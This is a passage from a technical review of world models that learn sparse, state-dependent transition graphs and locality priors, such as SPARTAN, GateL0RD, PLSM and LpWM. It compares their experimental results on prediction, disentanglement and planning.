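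| Model | Chemical, training | Chemical, 2 noisy nodes | Chemical, 6 noisy nodes | Magnetic, training | Magnetic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 19.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| True fixed graph | 19.6 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Separate graph for each sample | 19.3 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| One graph per group | 19.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 |

Even a model with the true fixed graph did little better than a plain network in most of these tests. Its graph was correct for the environment as a whole but included arrows that did not apply when the root was red or the ball was not magnetic. However, the tests favour state-dependent graphs by design, since they always use the sparse context and disturb only variables irrelevant in it. Results varied widely between runs; the 4.8 in the magnet test had a standard deviation of 3.0.

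The groups seem to help because many samples share each graph. The method that infers a separate graph for each sample kept three of the six unnecessary arrows in a familiar non-magnetic state, and its graph for an unfamiliar one was entirely wrong.

### SPARTAN's hard attention

A table of arrows has a fixed size, which is a problem if the number of objects varies. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, avoid this by computing each graph with a transformer, a type of network that can process any number of vectors, called tokens. Each token here describes one object. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.)

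In an ordinary transformer, each token collects information from the others through attention, a weighted average. Pitis and colleagues had proposed reading the graph from the largest weights. Lei and colleagues object that even a small weight can carry all the information a prediction needs, while a large weight may belong to an object that doesn't matter. Their model therefore opens or closes each connection completely:

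Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are vectors computed from tokens i and j, and σ again turns a number into a probability. If Aᵢⱼ is 0, token i receives nothing directly from token j. Because the vectors depend on the objects' current states, the connection from the ball to the robot can open just before contact and close afterwards.

Information can also take a detour, because the model has several layers. If the wall's token reads the ball's in layer 1 and the robot's token reads the wall's in layer 2, the ball influences the robot although no layer connects them directly. To include such routes, Lei and colleagues multiply the layers' matrices:

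Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

I is the identity matrix, included because each token also keeps its own information. The entry Āᵢⱼ is the number of routes from object j to object i, and a zero means that j cannot affect the prediction for i. The penalty is the expected sum of all entries, so it counts routes rather than arrows, and an influence that takes two routes adds twice as much to the penalty as an influence that takes one.

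A large fixed weight on this penalty can close every connection. Lei and colleagues therefore minimize the number of routes while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected model. Volodin's method also minimizes the number of arrows while meeting a target fit, but it uses one graph for all states. Training first improves accuracy and prunes connections only once the error falls below the target.

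The SPARTAN experiments used a version of Pong, CREATE (a simulation with balls, walls, ladders and cannons), and real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. The graph error is the average number of arrows that differ from the reference graph.

| Model | Pong, prediction error | Pong, graph error | CREATE, prediction error | CREATE, graph error | Traffic, prediction error | Traffic, graph error |
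|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| Fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

SPARTAN and the ordinary transformer predict almost equally well, but SPARTAN's graphs are much closer to the reference graphs. Lei and colleagues even gave the transformer an advantage by using the reference graphs to choose the best threshold for its attention weights. The traffic results are less certain because the reference graphs there come from people's subjective judgements of which vehicles matter to a driver.

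Lei and colleagues also removed objects that did not influence the object whose motion the models were predicting. SPARTAN's predictions changed much less than the ordinary transformer's. In Pong, where the true graph changes little over time, the fixed-graph model was also robust.

### Adapting to changed physics

SPARTAN can also represent changes in the rules of an environment. The training data for Pong and CREATE include versions with altered physics, such as gravity on one side of the court or a disabled cannon. Each version has an extra token. If a route leads from this token to the ball, the change affects the ball. Each training sequence is labeled with its version, but not with which objects behave differently.

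To adapt to a new version, the program searches for a token that fits a few observed sequences. With five sequences, SPARTAN had lower errors than the other models, both in familiar versions and in those not seen in training. In familiar versions, it often did as well as when given the correct token. The unfamiliar versions of Pong combined changes from training, such as a curved ball path and a left paddle that avoids the ball, while those of CREATE had different numbers of objects.

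Part of this advantage may come from the token rather than the sparse graph. Lei and colleagues adapted the ordinary transformer by fine-tuning the network itself, which may easily overfit to five sequences. They adapted the fixed-graph model with a token too, but it was already less accurate before adaptation. A transformer with extra tokens and no sparsity penalty would have been a cleaner comparison. Lei and colleagues also note that a completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, may not correspond to any token.

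### Who finds the objects?

SPARTAN's input is already divided into objects. In Pong and CREATE, Lei and colleagues supplied a mask showing which pixels belonged to each object, and a separate autoencoder turned each object into a token. In the traffic data, the positions of vehicles and lane markings were already available. Lei and colleagues list the reliance on "pre-disentangled object representations" as a limitation and leave training the encoder together with the sparse transitions for future work.

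The graphs are therefore good evidence that a sparsity penalty can make transitions interpretable, but they don't show that it can find the factors. Each token in Pong has 32 numbers, which could mix the ball's position and velocity in any way without adding an arrow to the graph. The experiments also include no agent whose actions the model must account for, so they test how dependencies between objects vary with the state, not whether each action changes few variables.

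The arrows also may not represent causes. Lei and colleagues give no proof that their method finds the true graph when the objects vary from scene to scene. If two cars always brake together, for example, a third car's motion may be equally predictable from either. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a planner that learns similar "causality scores" for objects, and warns that the scores measure relevance, not independently identified causal effects.

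Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to learning the objects from images. Their model, FIOC-WM, starts from the features of a pretrained image network such as DINO-v2. Slot attention, a method for grouping image features, collects these into one slot per object. Another encoder divides each slot into a constant part c, for properties such as colour and shape, and a dynamic part d, for position and velocity. A penalty on changes in c keeps it constant over time. Leaving out noise, the transition for object i is

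next dᵢ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

The sum includes only the objects j that interact with i at that step, according to a learned graph. The action a enters the equation for every object, so the graph restricts which objects affect one another but not how many objects an action affects.

In a world of simple moving shapes, linear probes found useful information about position and velocity in d, and about colour and shape in c. Grouping the features into objects had made colour and shape harder to read, and the division into c and d corrected this. The results support separating each object into two blocks, but the probes do not test whether position and velocity have separate variables within d. FIOC-WM's interaction graphs were also more accurate than graphs read from attention weights.

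Feng and colleagues also use the graphs for planning. To put a kettle on a stove, a high-level policy might first select an interaction between the arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy carries out each step. In Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system succeeded 81% of the time on single tasks and 70% on new combinations. With a graph that always connected every object, these rates fell to 63% and 52%. Without the division into constant and dynamic parts, they fell only to 77% and 64%. Worse predictions may not fully explain the larger drop, because the high-level policy also uses the interactions as its subgoals.

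The system still depends on a pretrained model to find the objects, and its interactions generalize mainly to familiar kinds of object.

### Recovering hidden parameters from local graphs

Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, do use state-dependent graphs to recover hidden variables. These variables are parameters such as masses and damping coefficients, which stay constant during a sequence but vary from one sequence to another. The model receives the changing states directly, as lists of numbers. If x is the state and θ the vector of parameters, the system follows

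next x = f(x, θ)

An encoder estimates θ from a whole sequence, and a decoder must reconstruct the sequence from its first state and this estimate. As with latent states, each estimated parameter can be a mixture of several true parameters even when the reconstruction is perfect.

The theory extends that of Lachapelle and colleagues and keeps its main premises, but replaces the action graph with a graph from parameters to parts of the state. It also assumes that different parameters produce different sequences from the same starting state. If the system cannot move between some regions of its state space, the guarantee holds only within each region.

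The graphical criterion for complete disentanglement also carries over. It requires that, for each parameter i, no other parameter influences all the parts of the state that i influences.

One of the test environments has four masses and six springs, enough for one spring between each pair. If the parameters are the spring stiffnesses, spring 12, which connects masses 1 and 2, affects those two masses. Springs 12, 13 and 14 affect mass 1, and springs 12, 23 and 24 affect mass 2. Only spring 12 affects both, so the criterion holds for it and, by symmetry, for the other springs.

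Five balls of unknown mass that bounce off one another fail this test. Over a long enough sequence, any ball's motion can depend on any other ball's mass, so every list contains all five masses. But the only masses that affect a single collision are those of the two balls involved. Collisions between balls 1 and 2 and between balls 1 and 3 therefore give the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which have only mass 1 in common.

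Baumgartner and colleagues show that the lists from different states can be combined in this way. The estimate of θ has to work in every state the system passes through, so it must satisfy the restrictions from all the local graphs. The two collisions isolate mass 1 only together. If balls 1 and 2 collided only with each other, their masses could remain mixed.

The example also shows why the other assumptions matter. The outcome of an elastic collision depends on the two masses only through their ratio. Unless something else in the simulation depends on mass, doubling all five masses leaves every sequence unchanged, which violates the assumption that different parameters produce different sequences. No sparsity penalty could then recover the overall scale of the masses.

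This argument does not directly apply to latent states. The masses stay the same before, during and after a collision, and any combination of masses can occur in any of these situations, so all the restrictions apply to the same code. But if the positions of the balls are latent, the encoder also has to represent whether two balls are touching. A restriction that holds during contact then applies only to the codes of states with contact, and the encoder may represent other states differently. A guarantee for latent states would need a further argument to connect the codes of states with and without contact.

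### Finding the parameters in simulations

Baumgartner and colleagues use SPARTAN as the decoder, so the objective is again to minimize the number of routes while keeping the other losses below a target. This makes training difficult midway, because the model first learns to reconstruct sequences, usually with mixed parameters, and must then reorganize its code when the sparsity penalty takes over. By then, the attention has often saturated, so its gradients nearly vanish. An extra penalty on extreme values of q · k keeps the connections adjustable, and it proved necessary in an ablation.

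The experiments compared four decoders in four simulated environments, with eight random seeds each. The fixed criterion holds in the environment with two particles, damping and a spring, and in the one with four masses and six springs. In both environments, SPARTAN and a decoder with one learned fixed graph reached MCC values close to 1, while a plain network and an ordinary transformer scored lower and varied more. In the two-particle environment, changing one of SPARTAN's learned parameters altered the strength of the spring on one particle and left the other particle's path unchanged.

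The fixed criterion fails for the five bouncing balls and for a particle whose spring goes slack near the centre. The fixed-graph decoder no longer separated the parameters for the balls and only partly separated them for the particle. SPARTAN still separated them consistently in both environments. The ordinary transformer also scored high with the balls, so a sparsity penalty is not always necessary. Its attention may already concentrate on the few objects that matter during a collision.

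All the decoders had roughly equal reconstruction errors, so differences in fit do not explain the differences in MCC. The comparison is therefore a direct test of the theory, but it is limited to small simulations, and the model requires the number of parameters to be specified in advance. Baumgartner and colleagues did not test whether the separated parameters help with later tasks.

### Gates that keep a variable unchanged

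Other models control when a latent variable changes instead of which variables influence it. Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, start from the idea that many hidden facts stay the same for long periods. A key remains in an agent's pocket until the agent takes it out. Their model, GateL0RD, is a recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one step to the next. For each variable in h, it computes

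- s = g(x, h) + noise
- gate = max(0, tanh(s))
- new h = h + gate · (r(x, h) − h)

Here x is the current input, such as an observation and an action. The network g controls the gate, and the network r computes a candidate value. If s is −0.3, the gate is 0 and the variable keeps exactly its old value. If s is 0.5, the gate is 0.46 and the variable moves 46% of the way to the candidate value.

The gates in standard recurrent networks never close completely. If a gate lets through 1% of a new value at every step, only 37% of the old value is left after 100 steps. GateL0RD can keep the value intact, and its loss encourages this:

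loss = prediction error + λ · number of open gates

The program adds up the open gates over all variables and steps. The output also depends directly on x, so the memory needs to hold only what the current input does not show.

In one test, the network had to predict the path of a billiard ball from its positions, so it had to remember the velocity. It updated its memory mainly when the ball hit a cushion. With λ = 0.01, only two latent variables changed per sequence on average. Gumbsch and colleagues take this as a hint that these variables represent horizontal and vertical velocity separately.

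In another test, the variables that an action affects also depend on the state. An agent's actions affect only the agent until it reaches a remote control, after which they also move a robot in another room. In an example sequence, a single variable of GateL0RD's memory changed when the agent gained control of the robot, so this variable recorded whether actions also affected the robot. GateL0RD still predicted well on sequences whose pattern of actions differed from training, whereas the errors of two standard recurrent networks on these sequences grew as training went on.

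The choice of λ matters, since setting it to 0.1 made the billiard predictions worse. Gumbsch and colleagues also say the penalty is counterproductive when the hidden variables change continuously.

Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, apply a similar idea to DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. In their model, VSG, each gate is either 0 or 1:

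new h = u · proposed h + (1 − u) · old h, with u = 1 with probability p

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and a target rate κ, not a count of changes. With κ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.22 for a gate that is certain to stay closed, 1.61 for one that is certain to open, and zero for one that opens with probability 0.2 at every step. The penalty alone therefore favours occasional random updates over a gate that never opens. The model has to learn from the prediction losses when an update is useful.

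Jain and colleagues tested VSG in a game in which an agent pushes objects to a goal but can see only its immediate surroundings. In the basic arena, VSG failed to deliver 1.4% of the objects it had found, compared with 14.7% for DreamerV2. In a larger arena, the figures were 25.0% and 33.7%. These results fit the idea that stable variables help an agent remember objects that are out of view, although better exploration or control could also have contributed to the difference.

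### Rare changes and few changes per action

GateL0RD's penalty counts changed variables, as a locality prior does, but the total does not depend on how the changes are spread over time. A robot that turns one joint in each of 50 steps receives the same penalty as a master switch that changes 50 lamps in a single step, because both cause 50 changes. Yet the robot example has only effect sparsity, and the lamp example has only temporal sparsity.

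Rare changes can favour separate variables, but only if the factors change at different times. Suppose two factors each change independently in 1% of steps. A code with one variable per factor averages 0.02 variable changes per step. If both variables mix both factors, each variable changes whenever either factor does, and the average rises to almost 0.04. But if the two factors always change together, both codes average 0.02 changes per step and receive the same penalty.

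Jain and colleagues state that VSG's latent space is not disentangled. One possible reason is that some factors change together. Another is that VSG's gates cover only part of the latent state. The model resamples the rest at every step, so it can store changing information there without opening a gate.

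## Other simplicity priors and gains in prediction and planning

Transitions can be simple in ways other than changing few variables. For example, an action may have the same effect in every state, or the latent state may move along a straight path. Several models predict or plan better with priors of this kind than without them, so a gain from simpler transitions does not necessarily come from locality.

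### The same effect in every state

*Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (Saanum, Dayan and Schulz, 2024) presents the Parsimonious Latent Space Model (PLSM), which penalizes how much an action's effect depends on the current state. PLSM does not penalize an action that adds the same fixed amounts to all 50 latent variables in every state, but it does penalize an action that changes a single variable if the state determines which variable changes or by how much.

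The idea builds on the fixed rotations of Quessard and colleagues. Saanum and Schulz (2022), in *Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, let the transformation vary with the state, but described each transition by a short row of bits and penalized bits that were hard to guess from the action alone. PLSM replaces the bits with a vector h:

- h = f(z, a)
- predicted next z = z + d(h, a)

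Here f and d are neural networks. The loss is

‖enc(x′) − z − d(h, a)‖² + β‖h‖²

If h is always zero, the predicted change depends only on the action. A small h limits the mutual information between the state and the change, given the action. Saanum and colleagues prevent collapse with existing methods, such as a contrastive term that pushes different states apart.

Representing a wall therefore takes little information about the state, whereas fixed rotations could not represent one at all. In a row of ten squares that ends at a wall, "right" has its usual effect when the agent is on any of the first nine squares and no effect when it is on the tenth. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, predicting the change takes 0.47 bits of information about the state, while specifying the agent's position takes 3.3 bits.

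This measure can also distinguish between state descriptions in which an action changes the same number of variables. A move in the 8-puzzle changes two variables, whether these are the contents of the cells or the positions of the pieces. With cell contents, the change that "up" causes depends on where the blank is and which tile it swaps with, which amounts to 4.6 bits for a random board. With the rows and columns of the pieces, "up" always moves the blank up one row unless it is blocked, and the total is 2.9 bits.

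But the penalty doesn't determine the axes. In the two-slider example, each action has a fixed effect in both the true code and the code rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty is zero for both. Nothing in PLSM corresponds to the step in Ahuja and colleagues' proof where sparsity removes the mixing.

Saanum and colleagues compared the predictions of a contrastive model with and without the penalty on six image data sets. The version with the penalty, PLSM, was more accurate over long horizons on all of them except Pong, in which the agent doesn't control the opponent's paddle. The gains were largest in two grid worlds with nine movable objects, where PLSM's predictions were close to perfect even ten steps ahead. PLSM also did better on noisy images and on scenes with fewer objects than in training. A version that applied the penalty to only half of the latent variables gave the best predictions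 in the Atari games.

Adding PLSM to the planning algorithm TD-MPC improved results in four of five simulated robot control tasks. It also helped another agent in several tasks with distracting videos in the background. The evidence from Atari games is weaker. Over 26 games, the average score rose from 61.5% to 67.1%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, but the score rose in only 10 games and fell in the other 16. UpNDown alone added 6.4 points to the average, and the average over the other 25 games fell by about one point.

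PLSM learns its latent variables from images. In scenes with four moving shapes, Saanum and colleagues could read the shapes' positions, sizes and orientations accurately from the latent state, but they did not measure whether each had its own variable. Their ablations support placing the bottleneck on the dynamics. Penalizing z instead of h made predictions substantially worse. Keeping only 15 features of h worked about as well as penalizing its size. No ablation varied how many latent variables an action changes.

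### Straighter paths

Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, tested a preference for straight paths on LeWM, the model without a decoder to which Zhang and colleagues added their world head. If vₜ is the change in the latent state at step t, the extra loss is

λ · E[1 − cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁)]

It is zero when successive changes point in the same direction, however many variables they involve. Since rotation preserves angles, this prior doesn't favour the true axes either.

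The program plans with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps those that end closest to the goal in latent space, and samples new sequences around them. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Penalty λ | TwoRoom | PushT | Reacher | Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
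| 0 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 82.3 | 76.7 |
| 0.005 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 |
| 0.02 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.7 | 54.7 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.0 | 20.7 | 84.3 | 87.3 |

The penalty strength that gave the best results in TwoRoom and Cube ruined planning in PushT. Stronger penalties generally made the predictions less sensitive to actions, so different action sequences led to more similar predicted futures. That can leave the planner unable to tell good sequences from bad ones. Lower sensitivity is not necessarily harmful, since in Cube the strongest penalty reduced the average squared response to actions by 83% and success still rose by more than ten points. Zhu and colleagues found that the penalty tended to preserve more of the differences in the direction of the goal.

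They also rescaled the part of trained models' response to actions that a linear model couldn't explain. This changed which action sequences the planner chose and how often it succeeded, so the response to actions affects planning. The experiments used learned latent states but did not test them for disentanglement or vary the number of variables that change.

### Sparse codes and small predictors

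Kuang and colleagues' LpWM makes the codes sparse, which is different from making the changes sparse. In a step from (0, 3, 0, 5) to (0, 4, 0, 6), the codes are sparse, but both nonzero variables change. In a step from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (1, 4, 2, 5), only one variable changes, but the codes aren't sparse because no variable is zero.

The encoder sets all negative outputs to zero, and a loss term matches the latent variables to a Laplace distribution with its negative values also set to zero. This target also prevents collapse. In the planning experiments with different predictors, between 28% and 63% of the latent variables were nonzero on average. These codes are far less sparse than the one-hot codes that motivated the method, but Kuang and colleagues expected them to share some of the one-hot codes' advantage, which is that a simple predictor can learn their dynamics.

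Experiments compared LpWM with LeWM, whose codes are dense, using predictors of increasing complexity. In an easy navigation task, even the simplest linear predictor succeeded almost every time with either code. In PushT, the results differed between the two codes.

| Predictor | Parameters, with 384 latent variables | Advantage of sparse codes in PushT, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, sees one frame | 0.30 million | none (both fail) |
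| Linear, sees three frames | 0.59 million | 11 to 23 |
| Linear plus one nonlinear layer | 0.74 million | 24 to 57 |
| The same, with weights that depend on the state | 0.81 million | 36 to 45 |
| Transformer with one block | 5.6 million | little or none |
| Transformer with six blocks | 25.8 million | little or none |

Sparse codes thus reduced the predictor size needed for planning, but did not improve on LeWM once the predictor was large enough. Even with the largest predictor, they beat a second dense model, a version of LeWM that instead tries to prevent collapse by constraining only the variances and correlations of its latent variables.

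Part of LpWM's advantage with simple predictors may come from an extra nonlinearity rather than from its sparse code. LpWM sets negative predictions to zero, so its "linear" predictors are not entirely linear, as Kuang and colleagues note. The dense model has no such step. Methods designed for dense codes can also work less well with sparse ones. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) reports that a planning cost derived for Gaussian latent variables kept 87% of its benefit with codes like LpWM's.

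### Which variables are active

LpWM's codes can separate two kinds of information. Kuang and colleagues used a room divided into four or nine zones, each of which pushes the agent in its own direction:

next position = position + speed × action + push of the current zone

A linear probe identified the zone with 94% to 99% accuracy from a list of which latent variables were nonzero. The agent's position was easier to read from the sizes of these variables. The set of nonzero variables changed sharply at the borders between zones, even when the images did not show them, so the model must have learned the borders from the agent's movements.

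With randomly chosen goals in the four-zone room, LpWM succeeded 84.7% of the time and LeWM 65.3%. In the nine-zone room, LpWM succeeded 58.7% of the time and LeWM 50.0%. The factors were learned, and the probes show a useful division between zone and position. But the probe results don't show that any single latent variable stands for one factor, and the horizontal and vertical positions could still be mixed.

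In the cube task, the set of active variables initially changed with the wrong event. The size of the change from one frame to the next had a correlation of 0.87 with the movement of the robot's gripper, but only 0.05 with contact between the gripper and the cube. Kuang and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the active set, based on the Jaccard index. If variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in one frame and 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the next, the two sets share three of their five distinct variables, so the penalty is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Training uses a smooth version that also responds to changes in size. With a strong enough penalty, the correlation with the gripper's movement fell to 0.40, while the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and that with the cube's movement to 0.80.

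This penalty is the closest LpWM comes to a locality prior, since it favours steps in which few variables switch on or off. It counts all changes, whether or not an action caused them, so it is mainly a preference for temporal sparsity. It made the code easier to interpret but did not change planning success in the cube task, where goals were only 25 steps away and may have been too easy to reveal a difference. In the rooms with zones, it changed success with random goals by at most two percentage points in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, where the planner carried out its whole plan before replanning, success rose from 59.3% to 68.7%.

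### Predicting which objects move

Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, build locality into the predictor. A simulated robot pushes boxes on a table that holds three, five or eight of them. For each box i, one network decides whether it will move and another predicts by how much:

next poseᵢ = poseᵢ + gᵢ · Δᵢ, with gᵢ equal to 0 or 1

If the gate gᵢ is 0, the model copies the box's position and angle exactly. The model receives these values as input, and it is also trained on labels for which boxes moved. Because the factors are given, the experiment can test whether locality helps prediction but not whether it disentangles the representation.

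The gated model had 2.5 to 4.6 times lower error and 8.6 to 11.1 times fewer parameters than a dense network that predicts all the poses at once. Thakkar and colleagues also added the gated model's components one at a time. The table gives the average error per box from one training run, with metres and radians combined in a single number.

| Model | 3 boxes | 5 boxes | 8 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
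| Dense network | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.354 |
| One shared network applied to each box | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.187 |
| The same, predicting changes in pose | 0.221 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| The same, with a gate | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.081 |
| Predict that nothing moves | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.081 |

The gate brings the largest single improvement, but the model has learned little about motion. Predicting that nothing moves (last row) is almost as accurate, and equally accurate with eight boxes. On the boxes that did move, the gated model's error was only 1% to 10% lower than that of predicting no movement. Specifying which boxes would move did not help, so the difficulty is predicting how far they move. The gated model's advantage over the dense network comes almost entirely from predicting no change for stationary boxes.

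Over 20 steps, the gated model's prediction errors stayed far below the dense network's but rose well above those of a baseline that predicts no movement. In a planning task with three boxes, the gated model succeeded in 23% of attempts, compared with 15% for random actions, 0% for the dense network and 100% for a planner using the true simulator. Thakkar and colleagues do not consider the gated model's advantage over random actions significant.

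The loss also penalizes the average number of open gates, and varying the penalty's weight tests an explicit locality penalty more directly than comparing models does. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowered the overall error only from 0.146 to 0.143. The gate missed more of the boxes that moved but gave slightly fewer false alarms. In this model, the gate and its labels were useful, and the sparsity penalty added almost nothing. The test covers one training run with three boxes, and a penalty might matter more in a model without labels for what moved.

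### When the background has to change

Models that start from images can also save computation by predicting only what changes. *DDP-WM* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into patches and describes each patch by features from DINO-v2, the pretrained image network that FIOC-WM also uses. A small network predicts which patches will change substantially, and a larger one predicts new features only for those. A third component then makes small adjustments to the other patches.

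In PushT, DDP-WM succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 90% for DINO-WM, which processes every patch in the same way. DDP-WM also made 9.2 times as many predictions per second and reduced the time for one planning decision from 120 to 16 seconds. Yin and colleagues then removed the background adjustment and the masked cost, which measures the distance to the goal only in regions where the current image differs from the goal image.

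| Background adjusted | Masked cost | Success in PushT |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% |
| No | No | 62% |

Without the masked cost, DDP-WM succeeded only as often as the dense model, which appears to have used the ordinary cost. Sparse prediction alone therefore can't explain DDP-WM's higher success rate with the masked cost. It can explain the speed, since most of the computation goes to the few patches that change.

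The version that copied the background had a smaller pixel error after five steps than the dense model (427 wrong pixels against 524), yet it planned much worse. Yin and colleagues attribute this to DINO-v2's features for each patch, which depend partly on the patch's surroundings. When a block moves, the features of distant patches shift slightly although their pixels stay the same. Copying the old features omits these shifts and makes the planner's objective jump between similar actions. With the adjustments, the objective varied smoothly.

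This is another case in which the sparsity of a change depends on the variables used to describe it. A push changes a small region of the image but many of the features. The background shifts are simple in a different way, because most of their variation lies along a few directions in feature space. A prior that limits the number of changed features would penalize these shifts, even though planning needed them.

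"Disentangled" in the paper's full title refers to separating main changes from background adjustments. The image features are learned in advance and stay fixed, and Yin and colleagues do not test whether any of them matches a single factor. Their ablation isolates the effect of copying unchanged patches, and copying was harmful in this feature space.

### Stable factors and successful plans

*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents FactorWorld, which measures a form of disentanglement. FactorWorld starts from a frozen image encoder and learns one code for the agent and another for objects that move by themselves. The training data include 16 versions of each scene, which combine four paths of the agent with four paths of the objects. The agent's code should stay the same when only the objects' path changes, and vice versa. Although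 the codes are learned, people choose the two groups of factors and supply training labels for the true positions and movements, which keep the codes informative.

Shi and colleagues score a code by the following ratio, for which lower is better:

average change when the other factor varies / average change when its own factor varies

In MiniGrid, with a moving ball as the object, the method reduced this ratio from 0.51 to 0.13 for the agent and from 1.21 to 0.15 for the ball. In two driving simulators, the ratio for other vehicles fell but remained above 1, so the code for those vehicles still responded more to the agent's movement than to the vehicles' own. The ratio applies to two blocks of 64 latent variables and doesn't measure whether single variables match single factors. Even in MiniGrid, the separation was incomplete, since adding the agent's code reduced the error in predicting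 the ball's state by about 14%.

For planning, the program converts the latent state into a map of the agent, the goal and the walls, then searches for the shortest path. Using the separate codes to correct this map raised success in MiniGrid from 78.8% to 82.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.6 to 7.8 points, so the gain may be due to chance. The search method made a much larger difference, as planning with the cross-entropy method from the same original latent state succeeded only 13.6% of the time.

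Shi and colleagues also gave the planner the ball's code from a different episode. Average success stayed at 82.4%, which suggests that the correct code added nothing. The planner could still get information about the ball from the original latent state. The study did not vary how many latent variables change, so the result concerns separating sources of movement, not locality.

An earlier experiment used distance in latent space as the planning cost and changed only the ball's position. The planner kept the same first action in 40% of cases with the original latent state and in 90% with a code trained to ignore the ball. Yet the agent reached its goal in only 6 of 50 episodes with the more stable code, compared with 10 with the original. The samples are small, but they illustrate why stability is not enough, since a planner can consistently prefer an action that brings the agent no closer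 to its goal.
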